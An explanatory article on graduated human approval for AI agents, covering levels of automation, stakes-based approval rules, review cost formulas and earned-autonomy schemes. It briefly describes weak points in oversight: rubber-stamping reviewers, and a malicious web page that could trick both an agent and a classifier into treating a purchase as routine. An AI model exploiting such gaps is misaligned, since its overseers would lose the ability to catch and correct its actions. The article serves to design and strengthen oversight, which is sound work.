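# Graduated trust for AI agents: which actions need human approval, and how many teams do without it

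## What it means for a person to approve an AI agent's action

Under a graduated trust model, what an AI agent may do without a person's approval depends on the stakes of the action, the agent's record, or both. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Anyone who runs an agent has to decide which of its actions should need a person's approval. Published survey estimates of how many teams let agents act without approval range from under a tenth of respondents to well over half. Both the decision and the estimates depend on what counts as approval, and people use "human in the loop" for several quite different arrangements.

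### One agent, four actions

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to answer its mail. A buyer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent reads the order, which shows that the buyer paid $38 and that the parcel arrived two days ago. It sends an apology and refunds the $38. Later that day, a woman who sells second-hand cameras on the site asks for her weekly payouts to go to a new bank account. The agent changes her bank details.

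The model in an AI agent acts by writing requests as text in a fixed format. A refund request, for example, contains the tool name "issue refund", an order number and an amount. Ordinary software checks the request against the agent's permissions (which tools it may use, and on what conditions) and passes it to the payment system. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next request. When an action needs a person's approval, the software holds the request, shows it to somebody, and carries it out only if they say yes.

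The list of tools and the need for approval are therefore separate settings. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) count an agent's tools as part of its "agency", and use "autonomy" for how far its designers let it run without its user. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it keeps consulting its user, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They argue that developers can choose the degree of autonomy whatever the model is capable of, so the marketplace could use the best model on sale and still hold every refund for a supervisor's approval.

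Whether a person should approve each of the four actions depends on what a mistake would do. Reading the wrong order does almost no harm unless its contents end up in the reply. A bad reply may promise something the company then has to honour. A wrong refund loses $38. Changing the bank details moves no money that day, so it looks harmless in a log, but if the request came from a thief with access to the seller's mailbox, every later payout goes to the thief.

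### Four arrangements under one name

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses become training data. A supervisor who approves a refund may be filling all three roles at once. Smith (2016), in a law-journal article that used automated vehicles as an example, had already complained that casual use of the phrase obscures the system being discussed, because technical, legal and popular readers each understand it differently.

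If a person must approve each action beforehand and does nothing, the action doesn't happen, whereas under every other arrangement it goes ahead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, draws roughly this distinction between a human in the loop, who is a necessary link in the process, and a human on the loop, who stands outside it and can step in to correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes two further modes from the same taxonomy, limits that people set before the system runs and periodic review of logs. These four arrangements prevent different things.

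Prior approval means that a person must say yes to a specific action before the software carries it out. It can prevent any mistake the person recognises in time, including irreversible ones. When someone asks to change a seller's bank details, a supervisor who rings the seller on a number already on file can prevent fraud, but one who sees only "seller requests new payout account", and has no way to check, probably can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates prior approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping (approving requests without examining them enough to catch a mistake) as the volume rises. If the marketplace's agent handles 400 messages a day with five tool calls each, a supervisor who gave every call ten seconds would spend about five and a half hours a day on approvals.

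*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further, saying it is inherently impossible to approve each action of an agent on a long task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses the word "impossible". Taken literally, this is too strong, since software can hold two thousand requests as easily as one. But people have limited attention for reviewing them, so it is sensible to ask for approval only on some actions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, accordingly advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the human oversight regularly.

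Monitoring lets the agent act while a person or another system watches and can stop it. How much this prevents depends mostly on speed. If a refund clears in a second, the person watching can't prevent the first wrong one, though she may well prevent later ones. If the software waits an hour between each request and the payment, she has a real chance to stop every wrong refund, but she still has to notice it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and it relies on vigilance, which Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997 to decay. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a banking system that blocks suspicious transactions while an analyst can review and reverse the block. This is arguably not monitoring, because the customer's payment has already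 failed by the time the analyst looks at it.

Review afterwards means that a person reads what the agent has done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes a study in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. Their feedback came too late to change the answers students had already read. Review can prevent a repeat, and it can repair a reversible action, meaning one whose effects someone can easily undo. It can do more when the harm comes some time after the action. If the agent changes the bank detail on Tuesday and payouts leave on Friday, a review on Wednesday saves all the money, while a review at the end of the month saves very little. Some requests for approval are actually reviews, because the agent asks only after committing an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*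 (2026) describes such requests as notification rather than control.

In the remaining arrangement, nobody watches the agent. People decide in advance what it may do, and the software enforces those limits. In an example from datos.gob.es that is close to the marketplace, a company lets an AI system handle customer-service emails but decides which questions it may answer. The portal files this under "human in command", a category that also includes audits and the power to suspend the system. Without those, only the limits remain. A cap of $50 per refund will prevent a $5,000 refund even when nobody is watching, but it won't prevent smaller ones. A customer who discovers that the agent refunds every complaint under $50 can complain every day. The cap is also more reliable in the payment software than in the agent's instructions, because the software applies it whatever the model produces,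 while the model may fail to follow an instruction not to refund more than $50.

Most real deployments would presumably mix these. The marketplace might let the agent read orders freely, review a sample of its replies each week, cap its refunds, and require a supervisor to approve every change of bank details. When an agent reaches a limit, such as the refund cap, and the software passes the decision to a person, this is usually called escalation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering controls in this way according to the stakes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for human decisions at defined points, calibrated to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

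An unapproved action is one that an agent carries out without prior approval of that action, whether or not anyone monitors or reviews it. Three of the four arrangements produce unapproved actions, some of which are fairly well supervised. A manager who says in a survey that her company always keeps a human in the loop may be truthfully describing a weekly look at the logs.

Approving a plan is also different from approving an action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four forms of oversight work among developers who use software agents: setting limits and instructions before delegating, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and checking its output. Approving individual actions isn't a separate category. A developer who has agreed on a plan with an agent has approved the direction of the work, but she hasn't approved the forty file edits that follow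 unless she also gets to accept or refuse each one.

Approving an agent's actions does not necessarily involve much oversight. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires people to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, demands more than a human somewhere in the decision chain, and that real monitoring can be better oversight than perfunctory approval. They would reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, so a clerk who has to sign every refund would be part of the process but would not oversee it merely by signing. Few people who write about agents are this strict (the Singapore document counts approval checkpoints as a form of oversight), but the worry behind the distinction is sound. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that evaluators should measure whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, rather than just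 check that there is an approval button.

### The ten levels of automation

Engineers were grading approval long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list of what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at", as The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. A list like that assigns each task wholly to one side or the other. Undersea work didn't divide so neatly. Human divers were reaching their limits of depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the varied jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and from that report comes a scale of ten levels between full human control and none. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, it runs roughly as follows:

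1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it selects the case for reporting.
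10. It decides and acts with no regard to the human.

Level 5 requires approval before the agent acts, so a refund waits if the supervisor is at lunch. Level 6 can look almost the same on a screen, but the refund goes out if the supervisor does not respond. Levels 7 to 9 allow only review afterwards and differ in how the person learns of the action, a distinction the "loop" vocabulary misses. A marketplace that records every refund in a log anyone can check is at level 8. If the agent reports only the cases the model has classed as noteworthy, the marketplace is at level 9, and the reviewer is in a much worse position because the reports will omit any mistake the model failed to recognise.

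A single scale for a whole system is rather coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and let designers choose a level for each. Under this model, the marketplace's agent can read orders with no human involvement but need approval before it changes a bank detail. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. The supervisor who once issued refunds herself now reads requests for them, which is a different job and can go wrong in different ways. Newer level schemes for AI agents build on this work, as Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) acknowledge in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*.

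### Spending limits and second signatures

The ten levels grade the person's part in a decision but not the size of the decision. Ordinary business practice is a better precedent for that. Companies commonly let a clerk commit the firm to a small sum and a department head to a larger one, and refer anything beyond that to a finance director or the board. For large payments, many firms also require one person to enter the payment and another to release it, so that one mistake or one dishonest employee isn't enough to send the money. A refund cap gives an AI agent a spending limit like a clerk's. Prior approval applies the two-person rule, with the agent entering the payment and the supervisor releasing it.

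Financial controls designed for people don't carry over perfectly to AI agents. A clerk with a $50 limit can process only so many refunds in a day, and colleagues would notice if the number doubled. An agent could issue thousands overnight, so it needs a daily limit as well as a limit per payment. Finance departments already face a similar problem when employees split one large purchase into several small ones to stay under the threshold. A second signature is also an independent check only if the second person looks at the invoice. If the supervisor reads only the agent's summary, an error in the summary passes both checks.

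An engineer's rank can determine both whether their work needs approval and who can approve it. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has said that its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The same article raises the objection that the person who signs off can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the whole system fails. This objection applies to any second sign-off, with or without AI. Blaming the approver seems fair if they had the time and evidence to catch the mistake, but much less fair if they had to review two thousand requests a day.

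## Deciding which actions need approval by what they could cost

Many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a backup or reading a stranger's medical file, have no immediate cost, so a spending limit doesn't catch them. Frameworks for AI agents therefore consider several properties of an action at once. Most use the same five: how much loss a mistake could cause, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it would affect, how sensitive the data is, and how uncertain it is that the agent will get it right.

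### What counts as high stakes

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) splits risk into impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data or reach outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can easily reverse its changes. An agent can rebook a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it can't recall an email to an outside party. Changes that create an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, may also be hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task, and exposure to outside content that may contain hidden instructions. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026, with an update on 5 June. It may soon be revised, because the Singapore government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous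 agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". Two other properties it lists have less to do with stakes than with whether approval can work. The first is whether there is time for review. If an action must happen before a competent person could finish reviewing it, the company must either let the agent act without approval or not automate the action. The second is whether something independent of the agent's model can check the result. Another property in the paper is whether an adversary can shape the action's inputs, which on the marketplace applies to every email from a stranger.

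### Schemes that sort whole agents

Some frameworks assign one level of autonomy to the whole agent. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. An operator plans and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives preferences and expert advice while the agent plans and carries out the task. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached a consequential action that needs a sign-off. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

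Feng and colleagues run one request through all five levels with the same model and tools to show that the levels are design choices. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, she finds and downloads the data herself while the agent suggests search terms. As an approver, she supplies credentials and confirms the final report's format, and the agent decides everything else, including which dataset to analyse.

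Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes tasks that need expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. A graduated trust model is closest to the approver role, since the agent acts alone until it reaches something consequential. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. A company can decide this in advance by sorting actions into stakes tiers. Actions in the same tier share an approval rule because a mistake in any of them could do similar harm.

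A July 2026 paper from ExxonMobil complains that the five roles come with no procedure for choosing between them. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, supply one by scoring each agent twice. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation such as a supply chain. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

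| Permission level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A bounded task, when someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a workflow | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and the limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Decide and act under a policy | Write the policy |

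An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable and lowers the permission level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application.

ExxonMobil gives two deployed systems one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could plan and run the whole repair (C4), but people approve its consequential steps (A3), because filling gaps incorrectly can corrupt every system that uses the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is permanent once the equipment is down the well, and engineers have no independent record to check the system's conclusions against. The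 sensor data does have such a record, and people can reverse the repairs.

The procedure is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step to the company, which must use its own questionnaires to decide what risk is acceptable, so two firms could follow the same flowchart and assign the same agent different levels. The higher levels also allow some irreversible actions without approval. At A3, each action must be approved by a person, be reversible, or have some safeguard against harm. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions without approval, and its safety depends on the goal and limits that people wrote beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

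Under Liu and colleagues' TrustX framework, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity, authority to act and "blast radius", which runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores. The framework also uses an average score of 1.5 as the cut-off between low and medium risk, but the average never changes the result, because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium-risk. The tier therefore matches the agent's highest single score, except that an agent whose user is only an observer always counts as high-risk.

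Liu and colleagues' worked examples put agents that make purchases and payments in the medium tier, and put decision-support systems, where a person makes the final decision, in the high tier because some handle regulated data. That ordering makes sense if the main worry is a data leak, but the payment agents' scores seem inconsistent with the rubric. "Full transaction execution authority" scores a 3 in the rubric, while the example gives transaction agents a 1 for authority to act, the score for a read-only or advisory system. An assessor who followed the rubric would put an agent that can complete payments in the high tier. Liu and colleagues concede that different users may score the same system differently.

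### Schemes that sort single actions

Giving the whole agent one level of trust doesn't settle whether the marketplace's agent may issue a refund without asking. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, sets approval rules by type of operation. An agent may read data freely, and a low-risk change to a record needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The company running the agent can adjust these requirements based on signals such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. If nobody responds within the time limit, the system usually blocks the action.

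IMDA says approval is needed for high-stakes actions, such as edits to sensitive data, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the median length. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and handles files for its user. A language model decides whether each proposed action needs approval. Its instructions are to require approval for purchases, emails and form submissions, and whenever it is unsure.

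None of the three discusses a marketplace refund or a change of bank details by name, but their general rules would place the four actions roughly like this:

| Action | AWS | IMDA | *Magentic-UI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | No approval | Not among the suggested checkpoints | No approval, unless it involves something sensitive |
| Email the buyer | Stricter approval | Approval, as irreversible | Approval |
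| Refund $40 | Stricter approval | Approval in one passage, only above a set amount in another | Approval at any amount |
| Change a seller's bank details | One reviewer, unless the company classes it as higher-risk | Approval, as an edit to sensitive data | Approval, if the agent submits a form |

All three would hold the email, which is awkward for an agent whose main job is answering mail. AWS suggests a persistent trust grant, which lets a reviewer approve a specific pattern of action once so that later actions matching it go ahead without individual approval. A standard apology that promises no money might qualify. AWS says each grant should be narrow and revocable, and warns against approving a whole type of operation without limits.

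Guidance on small payments such as the refund is inconsistent. IMDA lists "making payments" among irreversible actions that need approval, with no minimum, but elsewhere in the same document it describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar problem. It says to escalate if the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit, and it gives purchases as an example of an irreversible action. Because any one of these conditions is enough, every purchase goes to a person, whatever the spending limit. A company that wants a $50 limit to work has to take small purchases off the irreversible list.

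IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an enterprise software firm, set its approval rules by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the mapping between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions.

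AWS's baseline would require a reviewer for many of the tickets that Dayos automates, since resetting a password changes a record. Dayos's own tiers also seem to overlap. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, but granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. Dayos presumably means the lowest tier for routine requests. The requester confirms the agent's proposed fix, but that doesn't protect against an impostor asking for someone else's password.

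### When approval is worth its cost

Sorting actions by stakes doesn't show where approval starts to be worthwhile. A simple calculation can, at least roughly. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of that loss that the company could recover afterwards. Without approval, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L. A reviewer who catches a wrong action with probability d prevents that share of the expected loss, at a cost c in working time and delay. Approval therefore pays when

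p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

Reversibility matters so much because of the factor (1 − r). If the company can get everything back next week at little cost, requiring approval today prevents almost no loss, and a quick review afterwards is enough.

This example uses the kettle refund, rounded up to $40, and invented figures. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and the company can recover half the money from any wrong refund it pays. Approval then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.5 × $40, or $0.28 per refund. If each review costs $2, the company spends about seven times what it saves.

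Now suppose the action is a $20,000 transfer. Only 0.5% of transfers are wrong, the reviewer again catches 70% of them, and the company can recover 10% of the money. Approval saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $63, per transfer, while a more careful review costs $5. Approval is therefore well worth its cost, even though a transfer is only a quarter as likely to be wrong as a refund.

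On the same assumptions, approval breaks even for a transfer of about $1,590. If the reviewer has stopped reading closely and catches only 10% of mistakes, the break-even point rises to about $11,100. A $5,000 transfer would then no longer be worth reviewing. The $20,000 transfer still would be, but approval would save $9 rather than $63. A company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate could therefore set its threshold wrong by a factor of seven. Experiments on human approvers give some idea of realistic catch rates. The threshold also rises as p falls, which is the reason to give an agent wider permission as its record improves.

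A company can measure d by planting known errors among the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. This is more informative than the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. IMDA suggests tracking that rate because a low one may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. In the transfer illustration, so few transfers are wrong that a good reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes would refuse only about one in 286. Planted errors would reveal the difference between that reviewer and one who approved everything, even though their override rates would be almost the same.

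The rule assumes that a loss of $2 million is exactly a hundred times worse than a loss of $20,000, which is false for a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt. It also leaves out the cost of good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses, although the company could add that cost to c. L ought to include losses to other people. If a thief redirects a seller's payouts, for example, the marketplace may lose little money while the seller loses a month's income. Companies in regulated industries are also not entirely free to set their own thresholds, and financial regulators have their own guidance.

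### Where sorting by stakes goes wrong

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of L. For the change of bank details, L would be zero if it counted only the money that moves that day, so it should also include later payments sent to the wrong account. If the seller receives $1,500 a week and takes four weeks to notice the missing payments, L is $6,000. If 1% of such requests are fraudulent and the company can recover 10% of the money, a supervisor who phones the seller and catches 70% of frauds saves an average of about $38 per request, probably well above the cost of a phone call. If she sees only the agent's summary and catches 5%, she saves an average of $2.70.

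Actions that look harmless one at a time can also add up to serious harm. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, causing orders elsewhere in the supply chain to be far too large or too small. On the marketplace, no single $40 refund justifies a $2 review. But the rule applies to each refund separately, and an agent's mistakes often share a cause. If the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds 500 ineligible buyers overnight, it pays out $20,000, half of it unrecoverable. With a daily limit of, say, $1,000, the software would stop the agent early and ask a person whether to continue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which the software that coordinates several agents can call in a person when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual, even if no individual action would trigger a review.

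*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* builds accumulation into a formula. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that go unreviewed, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise, which is the rule above with a perfect reviewer. If errors do spread, it can be best to review some actions even when each one alone does less harm than a review costs. The best share to leave unreviewed is then (c − h)/(2βh), if this is between 0 and 1.

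The paper gives an optimum of 78% when harm is a third of the review cost, 8% when it is four-fifths, and zero when harm exceeds the review cost. The two non-zero figures fit the formula if β is 1.5 and "a third" means 0.3. At exactly one third, the formula gives 67%. Hardly anyone will know h precisely enough to tell 0.3 from one third, so the formula is better for showing that some sampling is worthwhile than for setting the sample size. It also treats all of an agent's actions alike, so it can't show which ones to review.

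Either fixed rules or a language model can assign actions to tiers. AWS would accept a model's opinion as an additional input, but insists that fixed rules make the final decision, because a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could fall for the same trick. A malicious web page might trick the agent into making a purchase and also cause the classifier to label the purchase as routine. *Magentic-UI* relies on a language model, which sees the history of the task as well as the proposed action. One argument for using a model is that fixed rules can miss an unusual action that fits a familiar pattern. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, may run a command that a developer has already approved for fetching documentation, but asks for approval again if a similar command includes a suspicious extra instruction. One cautious way to combine rules and a model would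 be to let the model move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one.

No list of allowed and forbidden actions covers everything an agent might try. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends anything on neither list to a person. IMDA suggests denying by default any new action that no approval policy covers. Sending the action to a person is more convenient than denying it, but it adds to the reviewer's workload, and she may know no more about the action than the people who wrote the lists. Finer categories reduce unnecessary requests, but someone has to maintain them as the agent gets new tools.

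A team that wants its agent to be fast also has a reason to classify its actions as reversible. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test each agent, certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, and renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change. That would make it harder for developers to understate how independently an agent acts. But the certificate applies to the agent as a whole, so the company would still have to classify refunds and changes to bank details itself.

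### Whether any agent should act entirely alone

Mitchell and co-authors (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and conclude that developers shouldn't build agents that need no human control. The problems with sorting by stakes lend this some support. Nobody can calculate a safe threshold if L is unknown and could be enormous, as it may be for an agent with many tools and no fixed task, and an off-switch helps only if someone notices the trouble in time.

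Feng and colleagues partly agree with them that the risks of agents that a person only observes may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. But they allow exceptions, such as an agent in a closed simulation that can't affect the outside world, or a task so complicated that a person's intervention would make the result worse. The simulation exception seems fairly easy to accept. The exception for complicated tasks is harder to accept, because if users can't follow the work, they are also poorly placed to know whether the agent is doing it well.

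People can oppose full autonomy without requiring approval for every action. The danger of rubber-stamping, which AWS and *Agent-Native Applications* both raise, is a good reason not to require that much approval. In the rule, d depends on how many other requests the reviewer has to read.

Using the earlier figures, suppose the marketplace handles ten $20,000 transfers and a hundred $40 refunds in a day. If the supervisor approves only the transfers and catches 70% of mistakes, approval saves $630 and costs $50, a net gain of $580. If she must also approve the refunds and her catch rate falls to 10%, approval saves $94 and costs $250, leaving the company $156 worse off than with no approval. If her catch rate falls only to 40%, the net gain is $126, still far less than from approving only the transfers.

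A company that sets its thresholds one action at a time will miss this effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each risk tier, and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them. Once requests exceed that load, the company has to raise its thresholds, pay for more reviewers or give the agent less to do.

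## Giving an agent more freedom as its record grows

Approval saves less money as an agent makes fewer mistakes, so a company that measures those mistakes can gradually let the agent do more alone. Under earned autonomy, an agent gains wider permissions based on its measured record and loses them if the record worsens. Individual users do something similar informally when they loosen an agent's settings with experience. But *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake.

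A company needs a stated rule for when an agent gets more freedom. On the marketplace, the agent might begin by reading complaints while the staff deal with them. Next it drafts a decision on each refund, and a supervisor corrects the drafts. Once few enough drafts need correcting, the agent submits refunds for her approval, and later it pays refunds under $50 without approval. If wrong refunds become more common, the software restores the approval step. The agent's permission to change bank details stays the same throughout, because its record covers only refunds.

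### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit promotion rule. Each of an agent's skills has its own state:

| State | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observes, with no outputs | Provide the work it observes |
| L0 | Drafts in isolation | Review every draft |
| L1 | Prepares outputs for real use | Approve each one before it takes effect |
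| L2 | Carries out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Handle exceptions |

To move a skill from Pre-L0 to L0, a person only has to authorise it after a set number of observed sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people correct the agent. The system divides its outputs on one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs. For a window W containing |W| outputs, the correction rate is

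ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

where c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every output in the window. The agent moves from state Lᵢ to the next state, Lᵢ₊₁, if and only if

C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The conditions are as follows:

- C1 requires improvement: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), where Wₜ is the current window and Wₜ₋ₖ is the window k places earlier. Weber and Taneja use k = 3.
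- C2 requires a low rate now: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, where τ_corr is the highest correction rate the company will accept.
- SCORER is true if the company has a validated automatic quality scorer, Q. In that case Q1 also applies, and at least a share p of the window's outputs must score Q(x) ≥ τ, the lowest acceptable score. (This p is unrelated to the chance of error in the approval rule.)
- H_auth is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and 0 otherwise.

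Suppose the marketplace uses windows of 100 refunds, sets τ_corr at 4% and has no scorer. If the supervisor corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 3 refunds in four successive windows, the agent meets C1 and C2 after the fourth, and she may promote it. Taken literally, C1 excludes an agent that needs no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A company would presumably waive C1 in that case.

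The system can demote a skill without anyone's permission. It does so when ρ(W) rises above a limit, ρ_demote, or when its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds another limit, u_max. To regain the higher state, the agent must meet the whole formula again, with a new authorisation. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion, because a mistaken promotion can lead to harm from the agent's errors, while a needless demotion takes some reviewing time.

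Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and they too recommend planting errors. The rate is even harder to interpret at L2, where people see only the exceptions and so will correct few outputs even if quality has fallen. Unless the company keeps reviewing a sample, demotion will depend mostly on automatic checks.

### Promotion by score, waiting period or evidence

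AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* (August 2026) describes promoting the whole agent through four tiers, using a trust score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in tier T1, where it can only read and list. In T2 it can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions. In T3 it can execute and modify, and the software flags anomalies for review. In T4 it has full access, with an audit only afterwards.

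An agent is promoted only after its score has stayed at least five points above the bottom of the higher tier for a whole window. It is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or the software detects injected instructions. The separate minimum is important because an average can hide a low score on one component. AWS sets no minimum for accuracy, so an agent with perfect scores on everything else could stay in T4, which begins at 91, with an accuracy score of 64.

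Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) relies more on waiting periods and names its four levels after jobs. An Intern observes, a Junior recommends and acts only with approval, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal acts autonomously within its domain. Before promotion, an agent must spend two weeks as an Intern, four weeks as a Junior and eight weeks as a Senior. It also needs accuracy above 95% to become a Senior and above 99% to become a Principal, along with security checks, evidence of business value, no critical incidents and sign-off from named people.

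The framework also defines the 95% inconsistently. One passage describes it as accuracy and another as the share of recommendations that people accept, which they would inflate by approving recommendations without checking them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced in April 2026 that it had acquired the framework, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). In June, the Alliance released a paper on implementation, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), for open peer review.

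*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's permissions to evidence that can stop applying even if the agent has made no mistakes. If a company tested a trading agent in calm markets, the results are still valid after a crash, but they no longer apply because they don't show how the agent trades in one. When a condition behind the evidence changes, the software recalculates what the agent may do, up to a limit that a person has set. It also numbers each version of the agent's permissions, so it can refuse an order that was still in a queue when the permissions changed.

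| Scheme | What earns promotion | Who authorises it | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate on one skill | A person, each time | Many corrections or unfamiliar inputs |
| AWS | A high score over 50 actions | No sign-off specified | A falling score, a safety failure or injected instructions |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Time served, accuracy and four other gates | Technical and business owners, joined by others at higher levels | For a Principal, any significant incident |
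| Shajari | New evidence that applies to current conditions | The software, under a policy and ceiling that people set | Evidence that no longer applies |

### Which parts have been tested

AWS reports no test results. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose staff approved more than 95% of a Junior agent's recommendations without changes. The example has no comparison group and ends before the agent acts alone.

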